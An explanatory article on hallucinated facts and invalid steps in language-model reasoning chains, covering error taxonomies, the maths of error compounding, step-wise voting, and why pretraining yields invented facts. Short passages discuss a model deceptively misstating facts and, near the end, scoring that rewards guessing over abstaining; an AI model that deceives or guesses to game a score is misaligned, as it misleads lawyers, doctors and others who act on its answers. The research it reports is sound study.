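# Hallucinated facts and invalid steps in language models' reasoning, and what they cost in law, medicine and finance

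## Reasoning chains and the kinds of error in them

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues whatever text someone gives it. Many current models write out a series of intermediate steps, which researchers call a reasoning chain or trace, before giving an answer that should rest on those steps. The steps can go wrong in two ways. A step can contain a false or unsupported claim presented as fact, which most writers call a hallucination, or a conclusion that does not follow from the earlier steps. Either error can cause serious harm when a lawyer, a doctor or an investor acts on the answer.

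### How a model writes a chain

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) formalize this in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. The state at position *t* is the pair (*x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎), where *x* is the prompt and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the sequence of tokens written before *t*. The only action is to choose the next token *y*ₜ, which is added to the end of the text to form the next state.

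A language model predicts each token from the text so far, and nothing in that process checks the token against the world. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe the prediction as grounded in statistical correlation, and note that many researchers regard the resulting randomness and uncertainty as major sources of hallucination. The model also cannot delete earlier text, so a wrong date in the second sentence is part of the input for every later sentence. The model may correct the error, but only by adding text that says the date was wrong and continuing from a corrected one.

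Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write a reasoning chain as *T*, *A* = *M*(*x*, *C*), where the model *M* takes a prompt *x* and any accompanying context *C* and generates a chain *T* and an answer *A*, both as text. A user can prompt for a chain by showing the model a few worked examples with their steps or by adding "Let's think step by step". In their example, a juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. Asked how many blue golf balls there are, the model outputs only the answer, 4, unless the prompt includes the extra sentence, in which case it writes that there are 8 golf balls and therefore 4 blue ones.

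Prompting changes only the model's input, while training changes the model itself so that it writes out the steps without being asked. Developers train the model to imitate worked solutions, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever earns a reward. The resulting models are called reasoning models, and early examples include o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues see no obvious structural difference between most reasoning models and the chat models developers build them from.

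The choice of reward affects how far to trust the steps. An outcome reward, as Pan and colleagues define it, gives every token zero except the last, which receives a single score for the complete response. If that score depends only on the final answer, a chain that reaches the right answer through invalid steps scores as high as a sound one. Step-level rewards score each step as it ends, which requires some way to judge steps.

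### What the user gets to see

Users often do not see the reasoning chain a model writes. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, states that no display setting returns the raw chain. Users can request a summary, which a different model writes. Recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also tells developers that its interface does not show them reasoning tokens, and that one response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. A user in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* understood that hosted models offer a summary on request, while gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, gives full access to its reasoning.

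A user may see a model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it or neither. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, distinguishes between what a checker can do in each case. With a full trace, the checker can look for the place where the reasoning failed. With a summary, the checker can assess only the reasoning it discloses. With no trace, the checker can still test the answer against outside evidence, but should treat the hidden steps as unknown rather than correct.

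### Four failures, on one example

Yu and colleagues point out that the same wrong answer can come from different faults, and these need different repairs. A hallucinated fact is a statement presented as fact that is false or lacks support in the source it should rest on. An invalid step is one whose conclusion does not follow from its premises, even if the premises are true. Error reuse occurs when a later step depends on an earlier error. A new, independent mistake in a later step does not count as reuse, nor does an error that the model mentions and then discards. The answer can also contradict the reasoning chain that precedes it.

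Here is an invented example, with a fictitious statute. A buyer takes delivery of a defective machine on 10 March 2019 and sues the seller on 3 June 2024. The statute allows six years from the breach for a contract claim, so time runs out on 10 March 2025 and the buyer is in time. A model asked whether the claim is out of time produces this:

| Step | What the model writes | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
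| 1 | This is a claim for breach of contract. | Sound |
| 2 | The statute allows five years from the breach. | Hallucinated fact: the statute allows six |
| 3 | The breach took place on delivery, 10 March 2019. | Sound |
| 4 | Five years from 10 March 2019 end on 10 March 2023. | Invalid step: they end in 2024. The step also reuses the "five" from step 2 |
| 5 | The buyer sued on 3 June 2024, after that date, so the claim is out of time. | Error reuse: a valid comparison with a wrong date |
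| Answer | The claim is in time. | Contradicts step 5 |

The first error is in step 2, but correcting it alone does not fix the chain. If the period is changed to six years but the counting in step 4 is still off by a year, the limit falls on 10 March 2024 and the claim still comes out late. Correcting only the counting gives the same date. The checker has to fix both errors and then redo step 5. Correcting step 4 takes only arithmetic, but correcting "five" to "six" in step 2 requires the statute.

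The final answer, meanwhile, is right. Anyone marking answers alone would pass this chain.

In the table, the model reaches the right answer despite its steps, but a right answer can also follow from steps that contain errors. Suppose the model writes "five years" in step 2 and then miscounts, so that five years from March 2019 end in March 2025. The two errors cancel, and the model correctly concludes in step 5 that the claim is in time. The five-year rule is still wrong, and a clerk who applies it to the next file and counts correctly may reject a valid claim. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that, in tests on questions about images, models that had received no image still described one in their traces, even when they answered correctly. These descriptions were not noticeably different from those written with a real image available.

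Now suppose that the hallucinated "five years" is the only mistake. The model counts correctly to 10 March 2024 and, because the buyer sued in June, answers that the claim is out of time. Every inference is valid and the answer agrees with the chain, but the buyer gives up a claim that was good for another nine months. Reasoning models have made similar errors on logic puzzles. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) gave six models of that period graph-colouring problems, which involve colouring a set of points so that no two connected points match. According to Yu and colleagues, some of the wrong solutions may begin with connections that were not in the puzzle and proceed by coherent deduction from there, so a reader who looks only for gaps in the logic will find none. Wang and colleagues add that reasoning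 models' orderly, persuasive style makes hallucinated content look more credible and so harder to notice.

### Truth, support, faithfulness and intent

Calling step 2 a hallucination assumes that it should be checked against the statute. Often the task is to answer from a given document, which may itself be wrong. Say the file contains an old memo giving the limit as five years, and the user has told the model to rely on the memo alone. The answer "five years" is then false but supported by the memo, while the true answer, "six years", is unsupported. Yu and colleagues use "factuality" for whether a claim is true and "source faithfulness" for whether the source supports it. According to Li and colleagues, the term hallucination first came into formal use in work on automatic summaries, where it meant content unfaithful to the document being summarised.

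Missing support also means different things under the two tests. If the memo has to support the claim and doesn't, the claim fails. If a lawyer searches more widely for legal authority and finds none, the claim may still be true, so the correct label is "unknown".

The faithfulness of a trace is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. A model could write five correct steps about a limitation period but base its answer on something else, such as a hint in the wording of the question. Checking each step against the statute and the calendar would not reveal this. A researcher has to change something, such as a step in the chain, and see whether the answer changes. Papers also use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with a source, so readers need to check which meaning is intended before relying on a claim that a method makes a model "more faithful".

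None of these tests measures intent. The same false "five years" might come from missing knowledge, a slip, training that rewarded the wrong thing or an attempt to mislead. Yu and colleagues use the word deception only when there is evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation. A false answer does not establish either, even if the model persists in it or contradicts itself. Researchers could get better evidence by testing what information the model had and by varying the incentives, for example to see whether "five" appears only when the instructions favour the seller.

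*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) found that models often get a fact wrong in a reasoning chain but right when asked about it directly. When a chain ended in a wrong answer, the researchers had a reference model locate the faulty step. If the fault was a false fact, the reference model rewrote it as a standalone question, and the researchers put that question to the model that had written the chain. In nearly 70% of the hallucinated samples, that model answered correctly. The paper treats these errors as sensitive to context and does not attribute them to a motive. Because such mismatches are common, a single one is weak evidence that a model was lying.

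### How published taxonomies divide the errors

Researchers have classified these errors in several ways, largely according to how they wanted to address them. A survey by Li and colleagues uses two classes. Knowledge-based hallucinations lack factual support or misuse the relevant information, and the natural remedy is to retrieve documents. Logic-based hallucinations arise from invalid inference or inconsistent chains, which the survey addresses with better reasoning methods. Similar labels can mean different things in different papers. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* uses "reasoning hallucination" for a trace that is logically coherent but factually wrong, which is close to the opposite of a logic-based hallucination. Comparing error rates from papers with such different definitions would be misleading.

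*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with training data or reality. *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) adapts that division to mathematical reasoning, with six classes. Three are intrinsic, meaning that a reader can detect them from the input or the earlier text alone. A step can conflict with information the user supplied (context inconsistency), contradict an earlier step (logical inconsistency) or disregard the user's instructions (instruction inconsistency). The three extrinsic classes are calculation errors, factual inconsistencies (which contradict real-world information) and fabrications (which nobody can verify against either the world or the context).

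The six classes fit the limitation example fairly well. Step 2 is a factual inconsistency, or a context inconsistency if the user had pasted in the statute. Step 4 is a calculation error, and the answer is a logical inconsistency if it is treated as a last step. Step 5 is harder to place because the scheme has no class for a sound operation on a bad input. The scheme also has no obvious class for a step that contradicts nothing but does not follow from what came before. The results did reflect the split between facts and inferences, though. On artificially inserted errors, small detectors trained for each class beat two general chat models on the three intrinsic classes and on calculation. The chat models did better on factual inconsistency and fabrication, which the paper attributes mainly to their size and wider factual knowledge.

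*Mirages of Logic*, an anonymous survey under review in 2026, classifies errors by the part of the argument that fails: premise, operation, logic or conclusion. Yu and colleagues, who describe it as the closest process taxonomy to their own, keep such local error types. They also ask whether later steps reused the error, whether the answer agrees with the visible trace, which of these questions the available evidence cannot settle, and whether releasing the answer broke a policy fixed in advance. Even a correct answer can be a policy failure if the policy required an independent check and nobody made one.

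Schemes for agents (models that carry out tasks over many actions) also separate facts from inferences. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), on industrial systems in which several models work together, defines a logical error as reasoning that does not follow from its premises, "even when those premises are correct". A separate class covers steps that refer to an observation or result that appears nowhere earlier in the run. In law, *LexAgentHallu* (2026) classifies mistakes in matching the facts to the elements of a legal rule as substantive errors, and a broken syllogism from statute through facts to conclusion as a reasoning error. It also includes premature closure, a fault absent from the limitation example, in which an agent settles on a criminal charge before reading all the facts, then cites only the statutes that support it. An agent that states its conclusion first meets this definition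 only if it also failed to consider the alternatives and its trace shows no balanced analysis of them, since many competent legal opinions open with the conclusion.

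## Estimating how errors accumulate over many steps

The limitation example had five steps, but reasoning models often write hundreds. Over that many steps, even a low error rate can leave most chains with at least one mistake. A short calculation gives a first estimate of how many chains contain no mistakes, and most of the research on long chains examines where the calculation's assumptions fail.

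### The simple model

Let *p* be the step accuracy, the probability that the model carries out a single step correctly. Assume that *p* is the same at every step, that an error at one step does not change the odds of an error at another, and that nobody corrects errors. Two steps are then both right with probability *p* × *p*, and a chain of *n* steps is right with probability *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.99, all 50 steps in a 50-step chain are right about 61% of the time.

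The same equation gives the number of steps *n* a model can complete at a chosen success rate *s*. Setting *p*ⁿ = *s* and taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this number the horizon length. At *p* = 0.99, the success rate falls to 95% after about 5 steps and to 50% after about 69.

| Step accuracy | Success over 50 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 95% success |
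|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8% | about 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 61% | about 69 | about 5 |
| 0.998 | 90% | about 346 | about 26 |
| 0.999 | 95% | about 693 | about 51 |

When errors are rare, cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can understate progress, because a gain in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on them.

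The 0.998 row also shows the effect of checking each step. If a model errs on 1% of steps and a checker catches and repairs 80% of those errors, the error rate falls to 0.2%, and a 50-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time. This assumes that the checker leaves correct steps alone. If it also introduced errors into 1% of correct steps, the success rate would be about 55%, lower than with no checker.

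The formula gives the chance that every step is right. The final answer can be right more often than that, since some errors do not affect it and others cancel each other out.

### LeCun's argument that errors must compound

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this algebra to argue that language models have no future in their present form. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) lets *e* be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. He adds, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." He was still calling such models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

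Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and identifies three premises: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). When Fridman asked whether the truth in the training data would pull the text back toward correct answers, LeCun said no. He replied that developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the prompts outside that set are too numerous to cover. He may be right, but this objection is separate from error accumulation, because a model that fails on an unfamiliar prompt can fail in the first sentence, whatever the length of the answer.

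Under LeCun's formula, if the error rate per token, *e*, were 1%, half of all answers would have gone wrong by about 70 tokens, and at 0.1%, by about 700. Yet reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. To get even half of its 10,000-token chains right, a model would need an error rate below about 0.007% per token. If a model does that well, either *e* is that small or one of the formula's premises is false.

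The constant rate is the easiest premise to doubt. In "The statute allows five years", a great deal hangs on "five" and almost nothing on "The". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore split the *n* tokens into *k* key tokens, with a high error rate, and the rest, whose error rate approaches zero as context builds up:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)^*k* × (1 − *e*_non)^(*n* − *k*)

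If a 1,000-token answer contains 20 key decisions, each with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens contain no errors, the answer succeeds about 82% of the time. If every token had a 1% error rate, it would almost never succeed.

The evidence for this model is indirect. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, but this doesn't measure where reasoning goes wrong. A fixed share of 9% also wouldn't refute LeCun's argument, because *k* would grow in proportion to *n* and the decay would still be exponential, only slower. Their stronger conclusion requires *k* to grow more slowly than *n*, or to stop growing. They offer this as a hypothesis and say that nobody has yet measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Still, the split is useful because people judging a chain can consider the number of decisions in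 it rather than the length of the text.

### When one error makes the next more likely

Sinha and colleagues tested the other premises with a task that is easy at every step. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the researchers supply a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. The prompt supplies all the facts and the whole plan, so the model can fail only in carrying out the steps.

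They ran Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn would have taken about 69 turns to reach that point. The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

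Accuracy may have fallen because the growing text was harder to handle, or because the model's own mistakes, now part of its input, made further mistakes more likely. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone explained part of the fall. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

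The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The extra failures were therefore new mistakes, not earlier errors carried forward. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they too got worse as the researchers injected more errors.

Thinking did remove the effect. In Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task, not just continue the text. They also point out that the software drops the thinking from earlier turns, so each turn starts fairly fresh. The models' traces did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting ordinary models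 to write out their steps did not remove the effect.

Other remedies helped less. When the researchers told models to recheck the total at each turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first but ran out of room for text sooner, while the Qwen3 thinking models made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped a good deal. That works here because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns.

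The result on thinking comes from tests in which the researchers planted errors in the answers to earlier turns, not in the middle of the trace the model was writing. A false premise near the top of a long trace may therefore still affect the rest of it.

The study also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With thinking, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If steps were independent, GPT-5's score would imply about one error in 10,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's about one in 2,000. Newer models have long since replaced these 2025 models, and the 2026 studies of long execution use other tasks, so the scores are not a guide to current systems.

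The evidence for self-conditioning is weaker outside controlled experiments. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks, which other researchers had annotated, and looked for cases in which an agent kept repeating its mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resemble self-conditioning. They caution that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in such tasks.

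Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) had described something similar two years earlier in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to settle, such as whether a number is prime. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and justified it afterwards. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and claimed in support that 13 × 745 = 9677. Asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the errors to the models staying consistent with their opening answer rather than to missing knowledge.

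Asking a model to write out its steps before answering cut the error rates sharply, to zero on one of the three sets of questions and to 30% or less on the hardest. But among the answers GPT-4 still got wrong, about 95% contained a false claim that followed from an earlier false claim. Writing out the steps removed the premature "No", but an error at step 3, for example, could still lead to false claims in later steps.

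Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in long factual answers from open models. In Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the largest. The title overstates what this means for a user, because the largest model was still more reliable than the smallest. After a supported claim, the smallest model's next claim was unsupported 74% of the time, against 29% for the largest. Multiplying by the two factors gives roughly 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the largest model's advantage shrank but did not disappear. Consecutive errors may also partly reflect a hard part of the topic, which Chakrabarti tries to control for by using only answers that mix supported and unsupported claims.

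Even when errors are not independent, the probability of a fully correct chain is still a product. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) writes it as *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, where each *p*ₖ is the probability that step *k* is right given that all the earlier steps were. Errors after the first don't lower this probability, because the chain has already failed. Self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, instead affects how wrong a failed chain becomes and how hard it is to correct. It also means that an accuracy averaged over whole runs understates the model's accuracy before its first error, because the average includes steps taken after mistakes.

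### Recovery from errors

LeCun's last premise is that a chain never recovers from an error. The standard reply, found in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, is that a model can write down a wrong estimate, identify the error and revise it, so errors need not accumulate steadily. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do this in 2023, but only in a limited number of cases.

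Miranda proposes a model in which a chain of reasoning is either on track or off track, and one that is off track can return at any step. If a chain on track goes wrong with probability 0.01 per step and a chain off track recovers with probability 0.1, the share of chains on track settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%. The share is about 91% at both 50 and 5,000 steps, whereas without recovery it would be 61% at 50 steps and practically zero at 5,000. Even a modest ability to repair errors therefore makes the share level off instead of falling toward zero. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to fit against data, particularly for systems with a hard checker such as a proof-verification program, and reports no results.

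Restatements of the pessimistic view still tend to assume that models cannot recover from errors. In *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Liao (2026) proves that a model's "decision advantage" decays exponentially with the length of its reasoning chain. Decision advantage is the probability that the model gives the right conclusion minus the probability that it gives the opposite. The proof assumes that every step shrinks the difference between correct and incorrect trajectories by at least a fixed factor, and that the chain has no backtracking or resets. Liao acknowledges that the first assumption is an idealisation, which the paper does not derive. The theorem is best read as applying to a single unbroken, unchecked chain, and Liao recommends breaking long chains into segments.

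### Splitting a task and voting on each step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates that advice with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In the paper, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, produced all of them correctly.

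Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt gave the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The software sampled answers until one of them was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong samples agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins the vote with probability

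1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power *n* gives the chance of completing *n* steps. With *p* = 0.999 and no voting, the chance of completing a million steps is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of *n*, which keeps long tasks affordable. But the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps requested per call, because two samples of a long sequence rarely match exactly.

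The formula treats samples as independent. To bring the real system closer to independence, the software discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding badly formatted responses also reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. One step still took 18 rounds of voting.

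Voting brought only marginal gains in the running-sum experiments, where Sinha and colleagues took a majority at each turn. This is probably because all the samples there shared one history, including its errors, while each call in the Hanoi system began from a short description of the current position. The Hanoi system had other advantages that a legal or medical question rarely offers. Someone had already defined the steps and supplied the strategy, and the correct move was the most likely answer at every step.

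*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tests a case where that last condition fails. In its puzzle, Checkers Jumping, the task is to swap two rows of pieces by slides and jumps. Again the prompt supplied the strategy and each call covered one step. Most steps were almost free of error, but on a few of them o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. Voting on those steps makes a wrong move more likely. If a wrong move has probability 0.6 and the right one 0.4, the right move is first to reach a three-vote lead about 23% of the time, and a ten-vote lead less than 2% of the time. The hard steps mostly differed between models, which suggests that a second model could help where more samples from the first cannot.

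Complete isolation also prevents recovery, because a call given only the current position cannot detect that an earlier move was bad. Pushkin and Abbé's system restores some context. It first samples several single moves and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, it generates eight-move sequences from the current position and from the one before it, discards those that contradict the moves already made, and takes a vote over the rest. With this method, o4-mini solved a 195-move puzzle in 76% of runs, and GPT-5.2 solved a 323-move puzzle in 80%. Voting over isolated steps solved neither puzzle. An error shared by every sample would still pass, because the system generates the longer sequences only when the samples disagree.

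A test with tools instead of puzzles also points to the need for the right context. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a message into a fixed-length code, through 196 tool calls, each dependent on the last. The model had to carry four large numbers from call to call. At *p* = 0.99, the simple formula predicts success in about 14% of runs. On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a code and 21 of them (62%) got it right, which implies a step accuracy of about 0.9975. But another 71 runs never produced a code, and some of those were aborted development runs, so neither 62% nor the 20% from counting all 105 runs is a reliable success rate.

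Success depended mainly on feeding the model's own reasoning back to it at every turn. When the researchers moved the same text from the reasoning channel into the visible reply, runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Less history was better in the running-sum task, but there the model needs only the latest total for the next addition. In the MD5 run, it must keep track of four numbers and its place in a 64-round procedure. When other copies of the model did the arithmetic instead of exact tools, a vote among three samples removed most of the errors.

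The failures were also clustered. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and none of the successful runs did. Average step accuracy would not reveal a fault like that.

### Estimating a real chain

When the steps differ in accuracy, the product *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ replaces *p*ⁿ. In the limitation claim example, with invented accuracies, the model classifies the claim correctly 99% of the time, recalls the statutory period correctly 85% of the time, reads the delivery date correctly 99%, counts the years correctly 98% and compares the dates correctly 99%. All five steps are right about 81% of the time. Using the average accuracy, 0.96, for every step gives nearly the same figure, but the average doesn't show which step is most likely to fail. If someone looks up the statute, the chain succeeds about 95% of the time. Verifying any one of the other four steps instead leaves the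 success rate at about 82%.

Only the steps on which the answer depends should be included when multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Background remarks and abandoned attempts may contain errors without affecting the answer. A fact that appears in six places counts once if the model copied it forward, since it had only one chance to be wrong. Separate arguments for the same conclusion raise the chance that it is supported. If two arguments each hold 80% of the time and fail independently, at least one holds 96% of the time. They do not fail independently if both rely on the same imperfectly recalled statute.

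When it is unclear how errors in different steps are related, adding the error rates is safer than multiplying the success rates. The chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the individual error rates, however the errors are related. In the limitation example the rates sum to 20%, so the chain is right at least 80% of the time. For long chains the sum soon passes 100% and gives no information. It is then more useful to split the chain at points where someone can verify an intermediate result than to refine the estimate.

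The step accuracies have to come from tests on similar steps with known answers, as Meyerson and colleagues did on a sample of moves before the full run. Small samples can mislead here because the formula magnifies any error in *p*. A model that gets 100 out of 100 test steps right could still have a true error rate of about 3%, at the 95% confidence level, and at that rate 50 steps succeed only 22% of the time. A 95% success rate over 50 steps requires a step accuracy of 0.999, and establishing that accuracy takes about 3,000 test steps without an error.

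## Judging which facts a model is likely to invent

In the limitation example, the recalled period was much more likely to be wrong than any other step. A checker with little time needs to spot such facts before looking anything up, and it helps to know how false facts arise. Sometimes the model lacks the information and guesses. Other times it misstates a fact partway through its reasoning, even though it can give the right one when asked directly.

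### Why training on true text still produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower limit on a model's error rate after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate a large body of text. They assume that every statement in that text is true. They expect real error rates to be higher, because real training text contains mistakes that models can repeat.

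The proof compares writing statements with sorting them. In the sorting task, a classifier labels plausible statements as valid or false. Half of the statements come from the training text, and half are falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns each statement a probability. Let *V* be the number of valid statements and *E* the number of possible falsehoods. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/*E*, the label is "valid", and otherwise it is "false". Then

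error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − *V*/*E* − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text.

The inequality comes from adding up the two possible sorting mistakes. Suppose a tenth of all falsehoods are above the threshold. Each has a probability of more than 1/*E*, so at least a tenth of what the model writes is false. Now suppose a tenth of the training text is below the threshold. If δ is small, the model also puts about a tenth of its probability there. Valid statements can account for at most *V*/*E* of that probability, and the rest is on falsehoods. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the sorting test.

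For birthdays, *V*/*E* is very small, since each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. A well-calibrated model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore write many false ones.

### A worked example with birthdays

The number of birthdays a model cannot learn depends on how complete its training text is. Kalai and colleagues use an estimator due to Alan Turing, in which the share of items seen exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. As a made-up example, suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays never appeared in training.

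Even a model that memorised the whole text has no information about those people's birthdays. Any date it names has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If it names dates as often as the source does, it will be wrong on about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of birthday statements.

The exact theorem subtracts correction terms. For a perfectly calibrated model and 100 million statements, it guarantees with 99% probability an error rate of at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues show that a suitable algorithm can keep the rate to about 20.1%, so the guaranteed minimum could not be much higher. With only a million statements, the minimum falls below 8%, because the corrections are larger for smaller samples.

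The number of once-seen birthdays matters because it can be used to estimate how many other birthdays the text left out. A model may remember the once-seen birthdays themselves perfectly.

Kalai and Vempala had already proved a version of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 paper extends it to cover prompts and the answer "I don't know".

### What the theorem assumes

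The birthday theorem applies to arbitrary facts, where each answer is random and knowing one doesn't help you predict another. Many facts are easier to guess. Someone who doesn't know a limitation period, for example, can still guess that it is a whole number of years, and probably a small one. With few plausible wrong answers, a guess is often right and the theorem guarantees less. A model can learn the format of a legal citation from other citations, but not the volume and page numbers, which would explain why invented citations look so convincing.

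The theorem also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic, and expect more errors where it fails.

The most important objection is that a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues raise it themselves, with the example of a program that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in their sense, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than the text it was supposed to imitate. Pretraining discourages this kind of miscalibration. If a model gives too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities improves its fit to the text, so training tends to make δ small. The title of the 2023 paper is still too strong for finished products, because developers train models further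 after pretraining and can teach them to abstain.

A model can also make errors when the question contains all the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The right answer is 1. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D" and "EEP" rather than as letters. Looking up a source would not have helped, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got the count right by spelling the word out.

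### Familiar names and unfamiliar details

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a search for one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model now long out of date. The researchers found internal features, or patterns of activity, that are active by default and promote a refusal to answer. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress the refusal. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers switched on the features for known answers, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

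The same mechanism can fail without anyone interfering. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that other people wrote. According to the researchers, the name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model did not have the specific fact. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) had reported similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Strengthening the features for known entities made those models invent details about unknown ones.

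The most obscure name in an answer is not always the riskiest one for a checker. A model may refuse to answer about a completely unknown name, but still answer when asked for an obscure detail about a fairly well-known person, company or case, because it recognises the name.

### Why scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues' second claim is that developers who tune models after pretraining to do well on common tests will tend to get models that guess. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it.

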